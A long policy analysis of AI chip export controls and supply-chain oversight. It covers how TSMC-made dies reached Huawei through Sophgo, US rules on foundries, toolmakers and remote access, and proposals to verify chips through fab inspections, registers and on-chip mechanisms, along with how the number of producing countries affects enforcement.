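TSMC complies with US export controls because the US government can fine it up to twice the value of an illegal sale or cut it off from American technology. But cutting off TSMC would also cut off Nvidia's chip supply, so that second threat is hard to believe unless TSMC openly defied the rules.

### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

The rule also depends on the foundry knowing who its customer is. In 2023 and 2024 TSMC made 7nm dies for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. In October 2024 TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B processor and found a die made by TSMC. TSMC alerted the US government and stopped supplying Sophgo, whose design matched the die. Sophgo denied any dealings with Huawei. The US government later put Sophgo on a trade blacklist, and the House Select Committee on China calls it a front company for Huawei.

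No exact count of the dies is public. The committee refers to "millions". Government officials told Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies that there were more than 2 million, and Lennart Heim of RAND estimated nearly 3 million. Huawei's 910C uses two dies, so 2.9 million dies would be enough for about 1.4 million chips before packaging losses. That is slightly more than all the AI chips Huawei made in 2024 and 2025.

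TSMC had the design files, but the Bureau acknowledges that it is hard to work out a chip's performance from them, and contracts can forbid a foundry from analysing them. A customer can also have unpackaged dies sent to another company, which combines them into something more powerful. Under earlier guidance, a chip with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more than 50 billion transistors was a warning sign for foundries. If Huawei's die was about as dense as Nvidia's A100, which TSMC also made at 7nm, it had roughly 44 billion transistors, too few to trigger the warning.

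In January 2025 the Bureau switched to measures that a foundry can check more easily. It now presumes that any logic die made at 16nm, 14nm or a newer node is for a controlled AI chip. The foundry needs a licence to ship it anywhere unless it can overcome the presumption in one of three ways:

- The designer has American approval or meets the conditions for temporary authorisation. The first approved list had 33 companies, including Nvidia, Google's parent company and Apple.
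- The foundry packages the die itself, outside China, and attests that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- One of 24 approved packaging companies does the packaging and attests to the transistor count.

A designer can get temporary authorisation if it is headquartered in Taiwan or certain other friendly countries and has no Chinese parent. It must give the foundry details about itself, which the foundry reports to Washington every quarter along with the name and quantity of each product. These designers have until December 31, 2026 to apply for full approval, after the Bureau extended the deadline.

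These rules would probably have caught Sophgo's order, since a Chinese company can't get either status and the die had too many transistors. The Bureau made foundries responsible for reporting partly because so few of them can make these chips.

The due diligence rule became less clear in May 2025, when the Trump administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, a related set of global licensing rules. The House committee warned that foundries might think they could again send unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China without the checks.

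In November 2026 the Bureau stopped letting designers rely on a transistor count if they or their parent companies are based in China, Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, Brazil or several other countries. The change is meant to stop Chinese-funded shell companies from splitting a design into dies that each stay under the limit, according to 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*. South Korea's foundries and packaging companies may lose business as a result.

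### The machines

A fab needs spare parts, software updates and visiting engineers for as long as it runs, so whoever controls these keeps power over it after the machines arrive. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML could even disable its EUV machines in Taiwan remotely if China invaded.

ASML needs a Dutch licence to send its advanced machines outside the EU. Since 2023, this requirement has covered some older DUV machines as well as EUV machines. The US government also has some power over ASML, partly because the company makes its EUV light sources in San Diego. But Dutch customs officers can stop a machine before it leaves, while American officials would often have to punish ASML afterwards.

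The US government can quickly restrict American toolmakers. According to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, the Commerce Department restricted supplies to the Chinese foundry Hua Hong in the spring of 2026 by writing to American manufacturers, although Hua Hong was not under trade sanctions at the time.

A bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking tools in China. If they refused, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their companies' machines. The Dutch foreign ministry called this kind of measure "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reported that ASML could lose up to $9 billion in sales.

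Supporters want to attach the bill to the annual defence bill. But Senator Ruben Gallego thinks the proposal is too broad and may have to wait until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026).

### Foreign-owned fabs in China

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to advanced fabs in China. The restrictions affected Samsung's and SK Hynix's memory plants there, as well as TSMC's fab in Nanjing, which makes 16nm and 28nm chips. Washington first gave the companies temporary exemptions, and later an open-ended permission called validated end-user status, which let them import approved American equipment without a licence for each shipment.

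In August 2025 the Commerce Department announced that Samsung and SK Hynix would lose this status on December 31, and TSMC soon learned that it would too. The department said it would license what the plants needed to keep running, but not what they needed to expand or upgrade. It expected about 1,000 extra licence applications a year. Around the end of the year, it gave all three companies annual licences for 2026 instead.

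The companies have to reapply for these licences every year. Samsung and SK Hynix have responded by spending more on upgrades to their Chinese flash memory plants through 2027, even though their access to Western tools is uncertain (Wang, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades*).

Licensing can also interfere with American industrial policy. SK Hynix's American subsidiary, Solidigm, plans to spend about $45 billion on two flash memory fabs in Marcy, New York (TechSpot, *US export restrictions on China threaten SK Hynix's plans*, 2026). In November, Washington was withholding approval for American equipment that SK Hynix needed in Dalian, China. The dispute threatened the New York project shortly before the end-of-year deadline for the tax credit, according to Wang's *US chip curbs on China complicate SK Hynix's US$45 billion NAND plan* (2026).

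The plants in Xi'an, Dalian and Nanjing don't make the main parts of leading AI chips, so these licences have little direct effect on AI. But the licences show that the US government can stop a fab in China from upgrading its technology, even though it has no power to inspect or seize anything there.

### Following the chips into data centres

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an AI chip could rent one abroad. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

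The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19. A seller needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million points of processing performance. An H100 has 15,832 points, so the limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s, which would draw only about one megawatt. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. Online shops and social networks can still rent chips to recommend products or posts.

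The rule also formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule and introduced the licences for the five countries that officials consider high-risk, including Malaysia and Singapore. The Bureau threatens to impose import restrictions and tighter controls on countries that tolerate evasion. It will need their help, because it has few ways of seeing who is using a data centre in Johor.

Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, under which the Commerce Department would choose how to verify where chips are. The options include inspections, statements from the owner and location signals. In a signal check, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers in 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away, since the message and reply each cover the distance once. That is precise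 enough to distinguish Texas from Shanghai, but not northern Vietnam from southern China.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, has called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

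*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) objects that the bill's "periodic" inspections, unlike surprise ones, would give smugglers time to move chips. The version that a House committee passed in March gives the department up to a year to require the checks. In early December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed a group of chip bills for the annual defence package (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, Political Wire, 2026).

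### Pax Silica and allied consent

The Wassenaar Arrangement, the older international forum for export controls, works by consensus and includes Russia. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan therefore negotiated their restrictions on chipmaking tools outside it.

Pax Silica, a newer US-led group, aims to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals to data centres. It had 24 member countries by June 2026, according to Prokerala's *AI security* (2026). Its projects include a $50 million system for verifying cargo in Panama. The United States and nine partners also signed a declaration on securing AI supply chains, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026).

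So far, Pax Silica has done more to promote investment than to coordinate controls. Prokerala's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026) quotes Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs it, as saying governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". Membership doesn't commit a country to American export policy. The Netherlands joined in June and was criticizing the MATCH Act by November.

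### What does a fab on US soil add?

Moving a fab to the United States adds little to Washington's legal authority over where the fab's AI chips may go, because the foreign direct product rule already covers chips made in Taiwan. The move mostly helps US officials check what the fab is doing and force it to stop.

| What Washington wants | TSMC in Arizona | TSMC in Tainan | TSMC in Nanjing |
|---|---|---|---|
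| To stop a shipment | Order the company to stop, or seize the goods | Order the company to stop, and ask Taiwan to seize the goods | Order the company to stop |
| To see production records | Subpoena or search warrant | The company's or Taiwan's cooperation | Probably China's permission |
| To inspect the fab | Legal powers at home | Taiwan's consent | China's consent |
| To stop production | A court order or emergency powers | Withhold parts and servicing | Withhold parts and servicing |

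Evidence is probably the biggest gain from having a fab at home. In 2021 the Commerce Department asked chipmakers around the world for information about their inventories and customers. TSMC replied but withheld details about individual customers. If a fab is in Arizona, US investigators can get a court order for its records and question its staff under oath. They can also check its wafer counts without asking another government.

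Making the dies in Arizona wouldn't necessarily have exposed Sophgo sooner, because TSMC would have had the same design files and the same misleading customer. Investigators would have found an accurate record of dies going to Sophgo, but not that they ended up with Huawei. To discover that, they would have needed to follow the dies after they left the fab or take apart a Huawei processor, as TechInsights did.

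When a company cooperates, a US order takes effect about as fast in Taiwan as in Arizona. In November 2024, within weeks of the discovery, the US government ordered TSMC to stop supplying Chinese customers with certain advanced AI chips, and TSMC complied. Location matters more when a company resists, because at a fab on US soil officials can seize particular wafers or prosecute particular people instead of threatening the whole company's supply of machines.

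The US government can also gain territorial power over chips made abroad by requiring them to pass through the United States. Since January 2026 it has been willing to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, but the relaxed policy covers only exports from the United States, according to the law firm Pillsbury. An H200 made in Taiwan therefore has to enter the United States first, where an independent laboratory tests it and the government collects a 25% tariff. Exporters also have to show that American customers have enough supply, and they can't send China more than half the volume they sell in the United States.

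A fab in Arizona makes the US government less dependent on Taiwan's consent, though Taiwan has usually given it. In June 2025, for example, Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its own export control list, so its officials can now punish violations under Taiwanese law. Having the fab on US soil would matter more if a future Taiwanese government disagreed with the US, or if China controlled the island.

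Even then, the Arizona fab would need Dutch machines and servicing, and most of its AI dies would need packaging abroad until 2028 or 2029.

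## How could inspectors track AI chips from the fab onward?

TSMC's dies reached Huawei in 2023 and 2024 partly because nobody followed them after they left the fab. To prevent this, inspectors could keep a chain of custody, a continuous record of who holds each chip from the wafer to the data centre. This needs little new technology, since fabs already count almost everything they make. Finding chips sold before the record began would be harder.

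### What a treaty might require

The fullest proposal is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. Under the draft treaty, an executive council led by the United States and China would make the main decisions, and a technical body would coordinate inspections.

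Article VI of the draft covers chip production. Inspectors would track logic dies and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from the plants that make them through testing, packaging and assembly, until the finished chips were running in a declared data centre. Any plant that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips until they could. The council could also cap the number of AI chips made each year, so that no country could stockpile them and then leave the agreement.

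The draft restricts chipmaking equipment more tightly than AI chips. Members could normally sell AI chips to one another as long as inspectors tracked the chips, but every sale of the equipment would need the consent of the whole council. Scher and colleagues explain that an AI chip is useful for only a few years, while a fab can produce chips for many. Without this rule, a country could join, build its own chip industry and then withdraw. Countries outside the agreement would normally get neither the chips nor the equipment.

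The council would at first consist of only the United States and China, so under the equipment rule Beijing could stop ASML from shipping machines to TSMC in Arizona, and Washington could stop it from shipping them to SMIC. A production cap might also leave subsidised fabs partly idle. Both governments would find these terms hard to accept.

### From wafer to data centre

A fab gives each wafer a number and records every machine it passes through, so inspectors can start by counting wafers. At the end of production, a test machine maps the working dies on each wafer. A saw then cuts the wafer, and another machine picks off the good dies and leaves the bad ones stuck to a film in their original positions.

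The good dies go to a packaging plant in sealed containers, and inspectors check the seals when they arrive. HBM stacks come from another company with their own count. The packaging plant reports how many chips it finished and how many it spoiled. At each step, inspectors do the same calculation:

missing items = opening stock + items made or received − items sent on − items destroyed − closing stock

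The answer should be zero. Nuclear inspectors use much the same calculation for uranium.

Each finished chip then gets an entry in a register. A printed serial number is easy to copy, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests identifying each chip by a secret cryptographic key inside it or by a physical fingerprint based on tiny differences between chips.

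Under the draft treaty, members would announce any transfer of chips at least 14 days ahead, and inspectors could watch it. Each country would update its chip register every 90 days. At the data centre, inspectors would check a random sample of chips against the register and install cameras to make sure none left. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction, so that owners couldn't report working chips as broken and keep using them. Clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could stay outside declared data centres.

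### Losing 1% of the dies

Suppose a fab starts 20,000 wafers a month, each 300mm across, and makes only AI dies of 814 square millimetres, the same size as the H100's die. About 63 of these fit on a wafer. If 70% of them work, the fab makes about 10.6 million good dies a year. Each finished chip contains two dies and eight HBM stacks. The table shows what happens if 1% of the good dies disappear before packaging, assuming the packaging plant spoils none.

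| Count for one year | Nothing missing | 1% of good dies missing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers started | 240,000 | 240,000 | 0 |
| Good dies reaching packaging | 10.58 million | 10.48 million | 106,000 |
| HBM stacks in finished chips | 42.3 million | 41.9 million | 423,000 |
| Finished two-die chips | 5.29 million | 5.24 million | 53,000 |

The missing dies would be enough for about 53,000 two-die chips a year. If each die performs like an H100, they would equal about 106,000 H100s, or an eighth of Huawei's estimated output for 2026. The draft treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about two years to do that many. If 106,000 worked together just as efficiently, they would finish in under three hours. A tracking system therefore has to be much more accurate than 99%.

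If a thief takes dies without changing the records, the theft is easy to see because the test records list more good dies than the packaging plant receives. A fab helping the thief can hide this gap by recording good dies as bad. Its yield would then appear to be 69.3% instead of 70%, and yields often vary by more than that.

Inspectors could catch this by checking the rejects. The fab's records would list 4.64 million bad dies for the year, but 106,000 of them, about 2.3%, would be missing from the films. If inspectors asked to see 200 rejects chosen at random, they would have about a 99% chance (1 − 0.977²⁰⁰) of finding at least one empty space. The fab would have to keep its rejects until the inspectors had seen them, and then destroy them under supervision. A reject may still be valuable, since chip companies routinely switch off the faulty part of a die and sell the rest.

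The HBM count is useful because the fab can't falsify it alone. The hidden chips would need 423,000 stacks, so the memory makers would have shipped that many more than the register lists in finished chips. The packaging plant could claim to have spoiled the missing stacks, but inspectors would ask to see them. The plant would also use extra interposers, the silicon layers that connect the dies to their memory. If one packaging wafer holds 15 chips, the plant would process about 3,500 more wafers than its declared output required.

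A fab, a memory maker and a packaging plant would all have to falsify their records by matching amounts to hide a theft. This protection is weaker when one company controls several steps. TSMC makes and packages logic dies but depends on others for HBM. Samsung can do all three, as could Elon Musk's Terafab if he builds it.

The HBM check also fails if the thief has memory that nobody tracked. The 13 million stacks that Chinese companies bought in late 2024 would have been enough for 1.6 million of these chips.

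### One plant or five

If five fabs shared the same production, each would start 4,000 wafers a month. The table assumes that each fab has four inspection posts operating day and night, and that each post needs about five people. Its other assumptions are equally simple.

| | One plant | Five plants |
|---|---|---|
| Chips a year from 1% of all good dies | 53,000 | 53,000 |
| Inspectors | 20 | 100 |
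| Rejects to check for a 99% chance of catching a 1% theft at any plant | 200 | 1,000 |
| Chance of a false alarm in a year, at 5% per plant | 5% | 23% |
| Typical error in the total, if each plant's count is 0.1% off at random | 0.1% | 0.04% |

Spreading the same production across five plants doesn't change the number of chips at risk, because 1% of the total is still the same amount. Random mistakes matter less, since an overcount at one plant partly cancels an undercount at another. Mistakes that every plant makes in the same direction, such as those caused by a fault in shared counting software, would not cancel.

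Inspecting more plants takes more staff. Inspectors also have more rejected dies to check, because the sample needed at each plant depends on the share of dies missing and hardly at all on the plant's size. False alarms become more common too, and each could start a diplomatic dispute if the plants are in different countries. If five fabs all send dies to the same five packaging plants, inspectors have 25 routes to watch, compared with one when a single fab supplies a single packaging plant.

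Five small plants make a large theft harder. Stealing 53,000 chips from one plant would mean taking 5% of its good dies, which is much easier to notice. Taking 1% from each would require helpers at all five. But someone who wanted only 10,000 chips could choose the plant with the weakest controls.

If an inspector costs $300,000 a year, 80 more would cost $24 million a year, about a thousandth of the price of a $20 billion fab. Getting permission to inspect is likely to be much harder than paying the inspectors, and some governments may refuse altogether.

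### Missiles and uranium

Governments have accepted inspectors at sensitive factories before. In the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union banned a class of missiles and agreed to thirteen years of inspections. American inspectors watched the gates of a missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors watched those of a plant in Utah. They could weigh any departing vehicle big enough to carry a relevant missile, and X-ray some, but they couldn't go inside the plants.

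Checking vehicles at the gate would not work well at a fab. The 106,000 missing dies would weigh only about 160 kilograms, so a thief could carry out each day's share in a coat pocket. Scher and Thiergart suggest using gate checks at data centres, where they would be more useful because a full rack of AI chips can weigh more than a tonne.

Nuclear safeguards are a closer match. Countries tell the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) how much nuclear material they have and where it is, and inspectors check these accounts on site. The agency also uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals to monitor the material between visits. Chips are separate items, so they are easier to count than uranium in powder or liquid form, which plants always measure with small errors. But border guards can detect uranium by its radiation, while AI chips look much like other electronics.

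Baker (2023) writes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the strongest nuclear inspection systems have had no known major failures. But an earlier system focused on sites that countries had declared and repeatedly missed secret ones. After Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections, governments greatly strengthened the system. Inspectors who counted only the chips coming out of declared fabs could likewise miss secret fabs.

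Baker estimates that inspections of AI hardware would cost governments about as much as nuclear inspections, or less. Companies might object more to the loss of secrecy, since TSMC would not want foreign inspectors near its newest process. Chipmakers could reduce this problem by designing sites they have not yet built, such as TSMC's in Texas, to be easy to inspect, much as IAEA guidelines recommend for nuclear plants. Planning a secure counting room and camera positions before construction is much easier than adding them to a working cleanroom.

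Inspectors could get access to fabs in Taiwan despite its disputed status. Taiwan isn't a party to the main nuclear treaty, but the IAEA inspects its nuclear sites under an agreement that also includes the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

### How soon could inspections begin?

Scher and Thiergart rate both fab inspections and a chip register as highly feasible and think each would take less than a year to set up. They rate tracking raw materials and machine parts as moderately feasible, with a setup time of one to three years. They have low confidence in most of these estimates, which assume that governments are as determined as the United States was after the September 11 attacks.

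Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, are more cautious, giving high ratings to tracking shipments and spotting new fabs but only a medium rating to fab inspections. The two papers share an author, so the difference probably comes from their definitions. A high rating in the earlier paper means the technology exists and only details remain, while a medium rating in the later paper means implementation would take significant effort.

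A year seems a reasonable time to put people and cameras in TSMC's main plants. Scher and Thiergart counted fewer than 20 fabs that made the most advanced chips. A full system would probably take longer, because inspectors would also have to agree with each fab, memory maker and packaging company on which records they could see.

### Secret fabs and chips already sold

Koopmanschap and Barten judge it infeasible today for a country to avoid inspection by building a secret fab. A fab for leading AI chips is too large and complex to hide, and it depends on a few suppliers, such as ASML, that would notice an unexplained order. If dangerous AI eventually needed far fewer chips, or much simpler ones, a small secret fab might become possible. Even then, the fab would be easier to find than the data centre using its chips.

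Chips already sold are harder to track, because it is too late to count them at the fab. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. About 1.1 million of the rest are in China, and 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Further research could probably trace many of these, but on the order of a million might remain untraced. Knowing who owns a chip is also not enough to locate it. Epoch AI had matched 15% of the chips to particular buildings, though it was looking only for large, visible sites.

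Satellites can help inspectors find large data centres. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. One with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. In a test, software that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all of the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape notice if its owner were actively hiding it.

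If the example fab lost 1% of its good dies, it would take about 19 years to leak a million chips. Existing chips are therefore the larger gap at first, although they will gradually fail or become outdated. Scher and colleagues argue that inspectors can't ignore old chips, even if new ones will soon outnumber them. The danger depends on how many unmonitored chips someone has. Better algorithms have also been cutting the computing power needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds a year, so a hidden cluster could become more dangerous before it wore out.

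Under the draft treaty, countries would have 120 days to find and register all clusters above the 16-chip limit. They could use sales records, power data, interviews with data centre technicians and tips from whistleblowers. This search gets harder each year without a register at the fab, because Nvidia alone adds millions of chips.

### Building the tracker into the chip

An on-chip mechanism is a feature built into a chip that reports or limits the chip's location or use. One design would count the chip's calculations, and another would stop the chip from working unless regulators renewed its licence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that such features could eventually allow the most accurate checks on what chips are doing, though owners might have to replace chips that aren't secure enough.

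The main drawback is time. Ansari gives 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough chips have the mechanism, based on estimates from a 2024 report by the Center for a New American Security. The table assumes that serious work starts in January 2027 and compares the resulting timeline with current plans for new fabs.

| Date | On-chip mechanisms | New TSMC fabs |
|---|---|---|
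| Second half of 2027 | In development | Arizona, second fab (3nm) |
| Mid-2028 | Earliest end of development | |
| December 2028 | | Kumamoto, second fab (3nm) |
| About 2030 | Latest end of development | Arizona, third fab (2nm or newer) |
| 2031 | | Texas (2nm or newer), if approved |
| Mid-2032 | Earliest widespread use | |
| End of 2034 | Latest widespread use | |

All four fabs should open before the mechanisms are in widespread use. However, the mechanisms are part of the chip's design, so an existing fab can switch to the new design when it is ready. New companies are a greater concern than the timing, since each would have to agree to include the mechanisms.

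Ansari expects that the chance to require these mechanisms will end between about 2032 and 2036, as China builds its own supply and developers learn to train large models on scattered computers. The mechanisms would arrive just in time for the earlier date on the fast schedule and more than two years after it on the slow one, though these dates are rough.

A device added to the finished chip could be ready sooner. Scher and Thiergart describe a small secure processor that would sit beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof case. They estimate that a version that reports its location would take one to two years to develop, and another year to produce and fit to existing chips. That could be done by 2030, but inspectors would need to locate the chips before fitting it.

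Someone would also have to check that the on-chip mechanisms were genuine. Ansari argues that breaking into chips one at a time would be too expensive even for a powerful state. A more serious risk is that a government secretly weakens the mechanism during design, fabrication or packaging, which would affect every chip in a production run. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes that inspectors at fabs look for chips that break the agreed rules, and Scher and Thiergart would have them review designs and test random samples. But Barnett and colleagues give this kind of check their lowest rating for readiness. On-chip mechanisms could reduce the need for inspectors at data centres, but inspectors would still have to visit the fabs.

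## Does oversight get harder when more countries make AI chips?

Inspectors can enter a fab only if the host government allows it. When more countries have fabs, inspectors must persuade more governments, and any of them could refuse. But if only one or two countries make the world's AI chips, those countries have a lot of power over everyone else, and they may use it for more than safety. Whether a wider spread helps or harms oversight depends mostly on which countries get the fabs.

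### The case for few producers

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI later, even if they see no need to now. One is that AI chips start to come from too many places to track. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting AI development, but he argues that governments would need much the same tools just to slow or steer it.

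Inspectors have fewer plants to watch when AI chip production is concentrated. Barnett thinks tracking new chips would be considerably easier than finding those already sold, but only while production stays concentrated. He also thinks a failure to track new production would be difficult to reverse, which seems right because a fab can run for decades.

Having few producers also makes diplomacy simpler. The United States and China lead both AI development and world politics, so they could negotiate a deal and then bring in their allies. Barnett expects this to get harder if more countries develop advanced AI or stop siding with either power. He doesn't say this about fabs specifically, but a country with its own source of AI chips would have less reason to follow the United States or China.

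He recommends that, at a minimum, governments allow chipmaking equipment only into countries likely to accept an inspection system later. The rule would be a small burden today, because ASML sells its EUV machines to very few customers. But it is hard to predict which countries will cooperate, because a machine that ASML ships in 2027 could still be running in 2045, after several changes of government in the country that received it.

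Barnett also admits that nobody knows how much spread would be too much, and concludes that governments should act early. That uncertainty is a good reason for caution, but it leaves open whether five host countries would be too many.

### Watching and refusing

Governments have used concentrated networks against one another before. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes how businesses build networks around a few hubs because hubs are efficient, and how governments with authority over the hubs then exploit them. These governments can watch what passes through a hub, which the paper calls the panopticon effect, after a prison design in which one guard can see every cell. They can also stop others from using the hub, which the paper calls the chokepoint effect.

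One of their main examples is SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels that carries payment messages between banks. By 2016 about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries used it, so a bank without access could hardly do business abroad. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012 the European Union, under American pressure, made SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks.

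TSMC is a similar hub for AI chips. A register of every chip it makes would let governments track the chips, and export controls let them block sales. Farrell and Newman add that a government needs suitable laws and agencies as well as a hub on its territory. For instance, the United States collected enormous amounts of data from American internet companies but had no legal means of making them cut off other countries.

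So many countries sell oil that no government can control the whole trade from one point. The AI chip market is still much closer to bank messaging, which has a central hub, but each new producer makes it a little more like the oil market.

### One supplier, two suppliers, five

If only one country can perform a stage of production, its government can cut off supply alone. Once a second country can do the same work, both governments have to block supply. *Hosting is not capturing* (2026), a study of Hungary's electric-car battery industry, concludes that no supplier holds a chokepoint when buyers can choose among several suppliers. That is too strong, because suppliers can still cut off buyers if they agree to act together.

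Suppose governments want to refuse AI chips to any country that won't accept inspections. Suppose also that each country with fabs has a 90% chance of agreeing to this policy, independently of the others. The chance that all *n* of them agree is 0.9ⁿ.

| Host countries | Chance that all agree | Chance that at least one keeps selling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 2 | 81% | 19% |
| 3 | 73% | 27% |
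| 5 | 59% | 41% |

The chance that all five governments cooperate is therefore only a little better than even. Spreading production across more countries weakens monitoring much less than it weakens a sales ban. If the five countries make equal shares of the world's chips, and each has a 90% chance of joining a chip register, the register will on average cover 90% of new chips. An incomplete register is still useful, but a ban may stop hardly anyone if even one country is willing to sell.

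The size of the willing seller matters too. An article published by the IMF (2026) argues that an alternative supplier with even 10% of a market lets a medium-sized economy withstand much of the pressure from a dominant power. The dominant power loses more when its rival grows from 1% to 10% than from the rival's later gains. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025) likewise find that a country's power rises disproportionately as it approaches control of the entire supply. They see this as encouraging because countries could protect themselves by finding new sources for just a few key inputs. The same effect makes AI harder to restrict, since even a small second source of chips removes most of the controlling country's leverage.

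An AI chip supplier may weaken oversight even with well below 10% of world output. According to Barnett, training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips. One percent of the world's estimated output in 2026 is about 350,000 H100-equivalents, enough for several such projects. A supplier that small could equip one determined government or company, though not a large country's whole AI industry.

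### Allies don't decide independently

The table makes five hosts look worse than they would be if all five were close allies. The Netherlands and Japan, for example, restricted exports of chipmaking tools in 2023 after Washington pressed them to. Suppose five hosts make one joint decision under American leadership 80% of the time and decide separately the other 20%. If the joint decision also has a 90% chance of being yes, the chance that all five agree is:

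0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.59 = 0.84

Five such allies would be slightly easier to coordinate than two independent countries.

One country's decision can also make others less likely to cooperate. Once four countries have stopped selling, buyers will offer the fifth a higher price, so its chance of agreeing to stop may fall below 90%. And if the group follows one leader, its cooperation depends on the leader's. When the Trump administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in 2025, allied governments had little reason to enforce something similar alone.

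### Steps that still have one supplier

An AI chip needs a logic die, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and packaging, so blocking any one of them stops production. Suppose five countries make logic dies but a sixth does all the packaging, and each again has an independent 90% chance of agreeing to refuse a banned buyer. The buyer then has a 41% chance of finding at least one willing seller of logic dies and a 10% chance of finding a willing packager, which gives about a 4% chance of finding both. Spreading logic production therefore weakens a ban only slightly as long as one other essential step stays in a single country.

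Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applies the Herfindahl–Hirschman index to the companies at each step, where a score of 10,000 means a single supplier. The table's last column describes what would happen to a country that already had a leading-edge logic fab but needed the other inputs from abroad.

| Step | Score | Equivalent number of companies | Effect of a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
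| Leading-edge lithography machines | 10,000 | 1.0 | No new fabs, but the existing one keeps running |
| Advanced packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 | Logic dies pile up without memory attached |
| HBM | 4,174 | 2.4 | Few or no finished AI chips once stocks run out |

ASML's monopoly is the most complete of the three, but a cutoff by ASML would take effect slowly. If the country left an agreement, ASML could refuse to sell it more EUV machines and stop servicing the old ones. The existing machines would probably fail gradually, and the fab could keep making logic dies until they did. A refusal to supply HBM or packaging would take effect within months, although more companies would have to take part.

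Cutting off a fab's chemicals may be another fast way to stop it. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) names several Japanese companies among the main suppliers of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating for wafers. A fab uses photoresist constantly and can't store it for long. In 2019, Japan tightened its controls on exports of photoresist and two other chip materials to South Korea. The two countries were in a dispute over forced labour in the Second World War, which was unrelated to the safety of any technology. Japan had real leverage, but South Korea responded to its use by spending heavily on other sources.

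### The case for more hosts

Governments that control the supply of AI chips could abuse that control. Sastry and colleagues warn that centralised power over computing could entrench inequality and help governments suppress dissent, and that companies might capture the regulators. Barnett and Scher want governments to be able to halt AI development worldwide, but they also see a risk of harmful lock-in, such as a stable global dictatorship. They rate that risk as high if the United States races to establish unilateral control over AI, and as medium under an internationally agreed halt.

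A buyer refused by one supplier can turn to a second, whether the refusal was justified or abusive. Suppose each host country has a 10% chance of going along with an abusive demand, such as cutting off another country's chips to win a trade dispute. With one host, the chance of a complete cutoff is 10%. If hosts decide independently, it falls to 1% with two and 0.1% with three. The less people trust the governments that now control AI chips, the more they will care about these figures relative to the first table in this section.

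More hosts could also make the rules seem fairer. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist a system that gives the United States so much power over them. He points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency works with its members' consent and can't shut down a reactor remotely. According to *Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem* (2026), export controls and the cost of fabs together exclude smaller economies from shaping AI. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) similarly argues that dependence on foreign suppliers weakens the EU's ability to guarantee its citizens' rights, so finding other suppliers helps protect those rights.

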